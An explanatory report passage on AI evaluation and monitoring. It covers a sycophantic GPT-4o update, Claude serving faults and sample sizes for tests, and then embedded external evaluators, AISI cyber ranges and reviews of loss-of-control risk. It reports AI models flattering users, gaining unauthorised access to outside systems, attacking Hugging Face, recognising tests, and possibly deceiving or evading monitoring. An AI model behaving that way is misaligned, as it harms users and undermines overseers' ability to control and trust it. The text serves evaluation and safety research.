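The Nairobi studies found a clearer effect on records than on patients. A similar problem appears in education. *Knowledge without Wisdom* compared 16 language models' ratings of maths lessons with trained observers' ratings and with how much the teacher's pupils learned over the year, adjusted for the pupils' earlier results and circumstances.

The study used Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of lessons and asks whether two measures put them in the same order:

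correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Five lessons make ten pairs. If a model and the observers agree on seven pairs and disagree on three, the correlation is 0.4.

Models whose ratings were closer to the observers' were no better at matching how much pupils learned, and in many cases their ratings were negatively related to learning. A school that chose a model for its agreement with experts could therefore favour lessons from which pupils learned less. Combining several models often made this worse. The models' ratings agreed with one another more than with the observers', so a unanimous vote could repeat a shared mistake.

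This was an analysis of existing data from four American school districts, not a trial, so it does not show what happens when teachers act on a model's ratings. Another limitation is that the models read transcripts, while the observers watched videos. Learning gains cover a teacher's whole year, so they are a noisy measure of one lesson. But random noise would normally push a correlation towards zero, so it would not by itself explain a consistently negative one.

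In software development, coding activity is an intermediate measure. As MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same developers, releases per unit of coding activity would fall by more than half. Downloads did not rise to match either. A company that measured only coding activity would greatly overestimate how much more software reached users.

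### Generalising from one trial

Random assignment makes the comparison within a trial fair, even when the trial's setting is not typical. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes internal validity, which concerns whether access to the model caused the observed difference, from external validity, which concerns the other people, tasks, settings and model versions to which the result applies. The guidelines treat a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about the effects of AI in general.

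They recommend that researchers state who took part, what access to AI they had, what the comparison was, how large the effect was, and over what period. For the second Nairobi trial, such a statement might read:

Between April and July 2025, a study at one private network of urban Kenyan clinics compared clinical officers' use of the same records system with and without AI Consult, a tool running GPT-4o. With access to AI Consult, the odds that a patient's treatment would fail within 14 days were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

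A rural public hospital differs from that description in several ways. Agweyu and colleagues note that Penda already audits its clinics and gives officers feedback, which may have left less room for improvement than in a poorer clinic. The effect elsewhere could therefore be larger or smaller.

The guidelines also warn about problems that older drug trials rarely faced. People in the control group may use a chatbot on their own, and a developer may update the model during the trial. In Nairobi, a configuration error briefly gave some control-group officers access to AI Consult. Because the field is young, the guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005 for claiming a new effect. The first Nairobi study's reductions in history-taking, diagnosis and treatment errors meet that standard, but its reduction in testing errors (p = 0.034) does not.

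### Time, cost and superseded models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published their paper in February 2026. The second Nairobi trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and its results appeared in June 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. Both papers reported results for GPT-4o, which developers had already replaced several times by the time of publication.

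Data collection for the chatbot trial took less than eight weeks, so much of that delay came afterward. The 1,298 participants in the analysis received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, although the doctors' and researchers' time would add to the cost. A developer could run a similar trial before a major release and repeat it with the same scenarios for each new model. The result would cover only ten medical scenarios and one country, so it could not replace trials of legal advice or coding.

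Trials of patient outcomes are much harder to fit into a release schedule. A common approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the average failure rate and d is the difference the trial should detect. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people. Allowing for similarities among patients of the same officer, as the second Nairobi trial did, a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1% requires about 7,100 patients, and a fall from 2% to 1.5% about 33,000. For modest changes in hospital admissions and deaths, Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate of more than 100,000. No developer is likely to run a trial that large before every release, so evidence on such outcomes will mostly have to come from monitoring after release.

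A new model can make an old trial's figures obsolete while the problems the trial found remain. Better medical knowledge will not by itself make patients mention every symptom or clinicians read every alert. Developers can use older trials to decide which problems to test for, then run a small user study to see whether they persist with the new model.

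## Failures found only after release, and what monitoring can catch

Some failures get through every test a developer runs before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a detailed account of one such episode from 2025, and the two episodes had different causes.

### A GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company's checks had shown before the release.

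| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed test sets (maths, coding, personality and others) | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| A/B test, with the update given to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by expert staff | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI also ran safety tests, but the ones that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, although its guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the experts' misgivings against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

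The A/B test came closer to real use than any benchmark, because the users asked their own questions. But it measured whether they liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The update also included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI uses the same kind of rating to judge A/B tests. A model trained on such ratings will tend to do well in those tests even if its answers haven't improved.

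OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened an older training signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty version for only a few days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

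The cause was sycophancy, which nobody had measured. Running the same tests in more countries or professions would probably have produced more good scores. Many more people were also asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

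### Three faults in the systems that run Claude

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to three faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
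| Engineers misconfigured some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A fault in a compiler, which translates code for the chips, disrupted the choice of words | 25–26 August | Claude sometimes lost the most likely next word | 4–12 September |

The compiler fault shows how hard such problems can be to reproduce. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and picking from the most likely. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token was sometimes dropped, and they added a workaround. By late August 2025, they had traced the problem to calculations at two levels of numerical precision, which could give different results for the most likely token. They fixed this in the code and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a second fault, this one in a fast method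 for finding the most likely tokens. The method failed only with certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

Anthropic's tests missed all three faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the scores were noisy. The routing fault initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If a model answers 90% of test questions correctly on a normal server and 50% on a wrong one, sending 0.8% of questions to the wrong server would lower the overall score by 0.32 percentage points. By the sample-size formula used earlier for trials, a tester would need about 140,000 questions before the change and as many after it to detect that drop reliably. A test that ran only on normal servers would show no drop.

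On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more of them to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. At that rate, the score in the example would fall by 6.4 points, and about 450 questions before and after would be enough to detect the drop.

Some users were harmed more than even the 16% figure suggests, because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, later messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message.

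The fault also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and affecting less than 0.0004% on Google's. A hosting platform can therefore act like a site, because the same model may give worse answers on one than on another.

Here the cause was a change in the serving environment. No test before release can catch a fault that engineers introduce months later. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company closed the incident on 17 September, although the routing fix was still rolling out to Amazon's platform. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on live systems.

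### Recurring local validation in hospitals

Anthropic's plan resembles the recurring local validation that Youssef and colleagues want hospitals to adopt. A hospital first tests a model on its own past records, then runs it in silent mode, fine-tunes it on the data collected, and repeats the tests for as long as the model is in use. The idea comes from software companies, where engineers routinely monitor and update live models.

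*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that an external validation supports a claim about one population at one hospital during one period, whereas companies sell a model across whole continents. It cites a study of 179 American hospitals by Singh and colleagues, in which differences between hospitals significantly affected a model for predicting deaths. Hospitals also respond differently to the same output, so testing a model's accuracy elsewhere can't show whether it will save money, disrupt work or treat groups of patients fairly at a particular hospital.

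The fine-tuning step needs more caution than they give it. They write that even a small amount of local data can help adapt a model, and they cite one that learned from a few weeks of cases to predict deterioration in COVID-19 patients. But ordinary further training on local images made the camera-trap model tested by Jeon and colleagues much worse. A hospital should therefore compare the adapted model with the original on new cases before switching to it.

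A bigger objection is that small hospitals may not have enough cases. Suppose a hospital has records of 750 patients, of whom 30 (4%) had sepsis. If the model catches 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 42% to 78%. With so few cases, the hospital also takes longer to detect a decline in the model's performance, and it has to start collecting data again after each model update.

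Staff and time also limit monitoring. Someone has to decide who really had sepsis, which may mean reading hundreds of records. Sepsis appears within days, but a hospital might wait years to learn whether a cancer model had missed a slow-growing tumour.

For hospitals with no past data, Youssef and colleagues recommend a pilot in silent mode. They argue that good performance at a similar hospital is not enough to trust a model, because no validated measure of similarity exists and two hospitals with similar patients may use different equipment and procedures. However, a pilot at a small hospital still tests the model on few patients.

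Combining local results with results from elsewhere would help. In the eleven tests of Epic's first sepsis model, the AUROC averaged 0.648, and the standard deviation for a new hospital, including uncertainty in the average, was about 0.066. Suppose the small hospital measures 0.75 on its own patients, with a standard error of 0.05. The usual method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

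- Weight on the local result: 0.066² ÷ (0.066² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.63
- Combined estimate: (0.63 × 0.75) + (0.37 × 0.648) ≈ 0.71

The margin is about ±0.08, compared with ±0.10 from the local data alone. As the hospital collects more data, its own result gets more weight. So external validation is still useful to a hospital that runs its own tests, provided the other hospitals are reasonably similar.

A small company that builds a product on a general-purpose model faces much the same problem. It may have few cases and nobody to grade them, and the model's developer can change the model at any time. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch.

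### What monitoring requires

A developer can learn more from its own traffic, since a popular chatbot produces far more cases than any hospital. To notice a problem like the GPT-4o one and act on it, the developer would need:

1. a signal, meaning a precise description of what counts as a failure
2. a sample of real traffic
3. a grader that finds failures reliably
4. a threshold at which somebody has to act
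5. the power to change or withdraw the model

For sycophancy, the signal might be a response that endorses a user's false belief or praises a harmful plan. User ratings are easy to collect but would have been misleading here. User feedback was more useful in the Claude case, where reports helped Anthropic isolate the faults. A developer needs several signals, including complaints, because a new kind of failure may not match any existing description.

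Rarer failures require larger samples to detect. Suppose 50 responses in 100,000 are sycophantic and an update doubles the rate. To detect this reliably, the developer would need to grade about 48,000 responses from before the update and as many from after it. If 1% of the traffic comes from schools, each sample will include about 480 school responses, far too few to detect a doubling there. The developer would need a separate sample for each group it wanted to protect and for each hosting platform.

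Nobody can read that many conversations, so another language model usually has to grade them. Suppose the grader catches 90% of sycophantic responses and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| Per 100,000 responses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic responses | 50 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 45 | 90 |
| False flags | 100 | 100 |
| All flags | 145 | 190 |

The true rate has doubled, but the number of flags has risen by only 31%. Each sample would now need about 132,000 responses instead of 48,000. Before the update, more than two thirds of the flags were false, for the same reason that most sepsis alerts are false where sepsis is rare. The developer can estimate the grader's errors and correct for them if people check some of the flagged and some of the unflagged responses.

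The threshold has to allow for ordinary variation. Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against real traffic and found that rates for many behaviours vary more from week to week than from one model to the next. A developer that checks 20 behaviours every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, will average one false alarm a week. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. The developer should set the threshold before a release, when there is less commercial pressure to explain away a bad result. OpenAI had no such threshold for its expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

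Finally, somebody must be able to act on what monitoring finds. OpenAI could change the model's instructions within hours and restore the old version within about a day because it controlled the servers and still had that version. A company can also restrict a service without shutting it down, as a driverless taxi company can by keeping its cars off freeways.

### Where monitoring fails

Privacy rules can reduce the sample and make the grader harder to check. During the Claude faults, Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to user conversations, especially those that users had not reported. This protected users but kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. An automated grader can scan conversations without showing them to staff, but staff then cannot confirm that its flags are right. They can check the grader on conversations that users choose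 to report, but these are a skewed sample.

Some harms never appear in a conversation. If a chatbot encourages someone to leave a job or stop taking a medicine, the consequences may come months later. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, a chatbot told a participant playing a patient with a bleed around the brain to lie down in a dark room. A real patient who followed that advice might never message the chatbot again, and the log would look like those of thousands of people with ordinary headaches. A grader can catch such advice only if it has enough medical knowledge and the user has mentioned the right symptoms. Otherwise, researchers have to follow up with users, as they did in the Nairobi trials.

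Many people use a general-purpose model through another company's product. If that company keeps its own logs, it has the conversations and perhaps the outcomes, while the developer has only the complaints that the company passes on. The company can validate the model locally, but it may be too small to notice a rare failure. If 200 companies each see one serious error, each may treat its error as a fluke. A shared system for reporting failures could reveal the pattern if the companies defined failures the same way.

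Monitoring is weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot sample traffic from other people's computers or restore an earlier version on them. It can publish a fix, but users may ignore it, and people who misuse the model have no reason to install it. A developer could offer a new model only on its own servers for a few months and monitor it there before deciding whether to release the weights. This trial period would not reveal what happens when people fine-tune the model or remove its safeguards.

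### Access for outside assessors

A developer that monitors its own models may have commercial reasons to play down what it finds. In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their own companies. Both had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

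Some of the most serious failures may happen before the public gets a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company's staff may have been using the model for months by then. The risk also depends on whether the company's monitors cover all of that use, which an outsider can't learn by testing the model alone.

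Anthropic moved first, announcing employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that METR's six staff have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic does not pay METR, and it encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on risk.

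A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has described its terms in detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce has done so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
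| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to undermine human control | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require certain kinds | OpenAI can request them for confidential information | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Claims based on talks with staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

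These arrangements do not yet give outsiders a general view of how released models behave. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing its first assessments as focused on training and internal use. These assessments could show that OpenAI's tests or monitors are weak, but they are not designed to estimate how often ChatGPT fails ordinary users.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" too, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI responded that assessors could ask to speak to other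 employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, even though METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

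Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners get their powers from the law, while METR's access depends on an agreement with Anthropic. According to IT之家, critics of the arrangement want stronger government regulation.

Practical standards are also at an early stage. OpenAI told NPR that none yet exist for embedded evaluations. Transluce will report its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and will list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

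## Tests for rare and severe failures

Monitoring after release works best for failures that a developer can notice and undo. It is a poor main defence against a model that helps someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, because the first case may already be a disaster. A developer needs evidence about such failures before release, and tests of typical performance provide very little, even when the test cases closely resemble real use.

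### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a developer tests a model on *n* independent conversations and sees no dangerous failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, a developer that sees no failures in 100,000 conversations can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000, or 0.003%. In their ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues used about the same figure as the lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour.

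That bound is far too loose for catastrophic failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of 100,000 has only a 1% chance of including it. The developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. Yet if each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had held just one conversation a week, the failure would have happened about 50 times a week.

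The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and that the developer notices every failure. If the 100,000 conversations are 100 scenarios, each reworded 1,000 times, and the wording makes no difference, then *n* is 100 and the bound is 3%. If the grader catches only 60% of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 5/n. False alarms are a bigger practical problem. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would flag about 30,000 of them in a sample of 30 million, alongside about three real failures.

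Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much searching it can take to find a rare failure. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have been online. That set left out some relevant transcripts, including the one containing the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources, using an automated filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

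Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, so a random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. But this average is misleading because all four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, where the risk was much higher than elsewhere. A sepsis model's errors can likewise be concentrated at one hospital.

### Testing more of the risky cases

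A developer can make a sample more informative by deliberately including too many risky cases and correcting for this afterwards. The overall failure rate is

(share of risky cases × their failure rate) + (share of ordinary cases × their failure rate)

Suppose a classifier marks 0.1% of past conversations as risky, perhaps because they mention dangerous chemicals. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain only about 100 risky ones. The developer instead tests 50,000 risky conversations and 50,000 ordinary ones, and finds 25 failures, all in the risky group. Multiplying that group's 0.05% failure rate by its 0.1% share of conversations gives an overall estimate of 0.5 failures per million. A random sample of 100,000 would have had about a 5% chance of containing at least one failure.

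The upper bound is over a hundred times the estimate. By the rule of three, zero failures in 50,000 ordinary conversations is consistent with a failure rate as high as 60 per million. A random sample of 100,000 with no failures would have given a bound of 30 per million. Oversampling measures known dangers much more precisely, but the developer can claim a rate near 0.5 per million only by assuming that the classifier catches nearly every conversation that could go badly wrong.

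Reweighting also requires knowing how much more likely each kind of case was to enter the sample. This is unknown for OpenAI's challenging prompts, which OpenAI picked after earlier models had failed on them. Williams and colleagues fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, relating earlier GPT-5 models' scores on these prompts to their failure rates in real traffic, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rates. Deployment simulation gave more accurate predictions than the line for six of the nine behaviours. Fitting the line also requires past failures in real traffic, and the most dangerous kinds should never have occurred there.

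If no past conversation resembles a danger, such as a complex cyberattack that no earlier model could carry out, the developer has no relevant conversations to oversample and no share of them to use as a weight. Williams and colleagues still consider stress tests crucial for such cases. Many of these tests measure whether the model can do the dangerous task at all, regardless of who might ask.

### Tests that underestimate a dangerous ability

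A hospital worries that a model will do worse on its patients than in the published tests. With a dangerous ability, the greater worry is that someone will get more out of the model than the testers did. Testers have limited time and money, and an attacker may build a better scaffold, buy more computing time or help the model when it gets stuck.

Testers can miss a dangerous capability if they make too few attempts. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and finishing 22 steps on average. If its true success rate was 30%, testers who made only three independent attempts would have had a 34% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who made ten would have had a 97% chance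 of succeeding at least once.

Tests can also be too easy to reveal the limit of a model's ability. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated, and METR could not use these tasks to put an upper bound on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend from earlier models and on extra information from Anthropic. This judgement may well be right, but it depends on progress continuing at about the expected pace.

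### The UK institute's hardest cyber test

Progress was abrupt on Zero Energy, a simulated network that AISI built with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). With a success rate of 78%, it would have had only a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so its true rate on this network is probably higher.

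The models had to take administrative control of the research part of a fictional company's network, given only that objective and no human help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median cost of $168 and a median length of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra runs. GPT-6 Astra cost $429 and took 42.6 hours.

The conditions of the test make real-world success look easier in some ways and harder in others.

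| Condition | Likely error in judging real attacks |
|---|---|
| AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards | Overestimates what ordinary users can do with the released product |
| Automated protection, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack | Overestimates success against an active defence |
| A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than planned | Overestimates |
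| One security feature was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Overestimates success against a fully updated network |
| Small network without cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear |
| No human guidance, and a limited budget and scaffold | Underestimates what a skilled attacker could do with the model |

The network's simplicity could distort the result in either direction. Old systems and careless users in a real network give an attacker more openings, but a large company may also have security tools that the simulation lacked. AISI notes that a network with no cloud services is unusual today.

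We can't assume these caveats cancel out, because AISI did not measure the size of each effect. It could measure them by changing one condition at a time, for example by repeating the test with defenders present or with an expert guiding the model. Researchers used the same approach when they built balanced training sets to isolate the hospital shortcut in chest X-rays. Even so, the result shows that these models can compromise a fairly well-secured network on their own under the stated conditions. It would be unreasonable for a developer to dismiss that ability just because the test network was artificial, though the perfect record can't be used to predict how many real companies an attacker would breach.

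### Grading the evidence on loss of control

A model's abilities are easier to test than its tendency to use them against its developer's wishes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to a loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The properties include strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a system copying itself without human help).

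Three of the authors independently rated each study on three kinds of validity, and the majority rating stood:

- Construct validity: did the test measure the intended property, or something else, such as a memorised answer?
- Content validity: did it cover the whole of that property?
- External validity: would the finding hold in real use?

Each rating was "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" rating made a study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, depending on what the study had found, the property was weakly plausible or implausible if most ratings were "caution", and highly plausible or implausible if most were "reasonable". These labels describe the strength and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" does not mean that the event is unlikely.

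None of the 19 studies had high external validity. Uuk and colleagues rated loss of control weakly plausible overall and gave six of the eight properties the same rating. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments, but the models may have been following patterns suggested by artificial prompts rather than pursuing a goal. The only two studies of autonomous replication had opposite results, so the evidence was speculative.

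The review rated the remaining property, situational awareness, as weakly implausible, although more generous scoring could have reversed the verdict. It covers models only up to mid-2025, and the verdict already looks dated for at least one part of situational awareness, since GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly every traditional test.

The review chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. A more balanced selection might have looked less alarming, which makes the cautious verdict more notable. But the review also warns that tests in constrained settings may underestimate the real risk. An artificial prompt can cause misbehaviour that a model would never show in use, while an artificial setting can lack the opportunities that would lead to it. A low grade for external validity therefore doesn't show whether a test overstates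 or understates the risk.

Better research may not raise that grade for the most dangerous properties. To learn whether a model would copy itself across the internet and resist removal, researchers would have to give it a realistic chance to do so. Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible researchers may never be able to run such a test. If so, the evidence is weak because people cannot safely test for these properties, and its weakness should not reassure anyone about the models.

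### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely, mainly because the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, they probably had no severe hidden misalignment, and safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if they were misaligned. For such a catastrophe to happen, a model must be able to cause it, try to, and get past the safeguards. If there is only a 1% chance that the model is able to cause it, the overall risk is at most 1%, even if the probabilities of the other two conditions are unknown.

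In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They found the safeguards and alignment training much less persuasive, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

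A safety argument based on a model's limited ability becomes weaker as models improve. If the chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe rises from 1% to 50%, the cap on the overall risk also rises to 50%, unless the evidence about behaviour and safeguards has improved. The Zero Energy result shows how quickly one ability can change between models from the same company, although breaking into a network is not the same as acting covertly against a developer. Among the limitations Anthropic lists are that models could change suddenly with scale, that they may be more aware of being evaluated than it believes, and that misalignment may appear only in some contexts, much as a medical model can have a hidden weakness at particular hospitals.

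The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. METR later had employee-like access and much more internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which considered a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. In November, METR also agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this danger.

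### Which hospital lessons carry over

All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took place on one network, so they are like many patients from one hospital. A single run on each of 12 different networks would give better evidence of how the model would behave on a new one. A safety claim should name the tools, budgets, safeguards and defences that the test covered, so that readers can see where the evidence doesn't apply.

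Researchers externally validating a hospital model leave it unchanged, because tuning it to the new site would make the published result look better than it was. A developer testing for a dangerous ability should instead tune the scaffold and instructions as hard as possible, because a determined attacker will. If the model then does better than in the standard test, the tuned result is the more useful guide to what it can do.

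Hospitals can use the average over sites as a first guess, but the average also matters less here because attackers choose their targets. Suppose a model can break into 10 of 1,000 company networks. Its average success rate is 1%, but at $168 per attempt, an attacker could try all 1,000 for $168,000 and get into 10. A prediction interval for a randomly chosen network would not describe that attacker's chances of success.

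Developers cannot use silent mode, the hospital's safest remedy, to test for the worst dangers, because they cannot responsibly let a model attack real companies or spread across the internet to measure how often it succeeds.

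## What counts as a site when one model serves open-ended uses

Medical researchers can test a model hospital by hospital because hospitals have four useful properties:

1. Researchers can list hospitals and draw a sample from the list.
2. Cases at one hospital tend to fail for shared reasons, such as an unusual scanner or a local way of writing notes.
3. A hospital persists, so last month's result is still informative this month.
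4. Someone there can act on a bad result, for example by changing the alarm threshold or refusing to buy the model.

Every prediction interval assumes that the tested sites resemble the untested ones, and nobody can check this without a list of sites. There is also little reason to group cases unless those in a group share causes of failure, because otherwise results would differ between groups only by chance. A developer of a general-purpose model needs a unit with as many of these properties as possible.

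### Five candidates

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, with the hospital included for comparison.

| Candidate | Can testers list and sample it? | Do its cases share causes of failure? | Does it persist? | Can someone there act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Yes | Often | For years | Yes |
| Deploying organisation | Partly | Often | For months or years | Yes |
| User group or language | Languages yes, most groups no | Sometimes | For years | Usually only the developer |
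| Task domain | Yes, once someone draws the boundaries | Sometimes | For years | Rarely |
| Scaffold and tools | Only where the builder shares them | Often | For weeks or months | Yes, the builder |
| Period or model version | Only past ones | Often | No | Usually only the developer |

The deploying organisation is the closest equivalent to a hospital. Its staff work from the same documents and often use the same standing instructions, and its managers can stop using the model. But a large organisation may use one model for customer letters, billing and recruitment, and the model can fail at each for unrelated reasons. Many people also use a chatbot directly from its developer. In the case of ChatGPT, the deploying organisation is then OpenAI, so all of ChatGPT would count as a single site.

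Languages are easy to list, and software can usually tell which one a message is in. A model may do worse across a whole language because its training data contained little text in that language. Other groups are harder to sample because a developer often doesn't know a user's age, job or state of health. Nobody is in charge of all the speakers of a language, so the developer is the only obvious party to report a bad result to.

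*Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) suggests borrowing industry classifications to build a hierarchy of task domains. Researchers would have to state where in the hierarchy they had tested an agent, for example under household tasks, then object manipulation, then indoors. That would make claims easier to compare, but a model may still fail in different ways on tasks that share a label. Summarising a contract and checking whether one of its clauses is enforceable are both legal tasks. A model may fail at the first by leaving something out and at the second by relying on outdated law.

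Changing the scaffold can matter as much as changing the location. In Patel and colleagues' work on agents for industrial equipment, Llama-4-Maverick scored 50% to 68% on ten scenarios when it looked up documents once, and about 90% when it could search in several steps. Searching in several steps took around two minutes, compared with 20 seconds or less for a single lookup.

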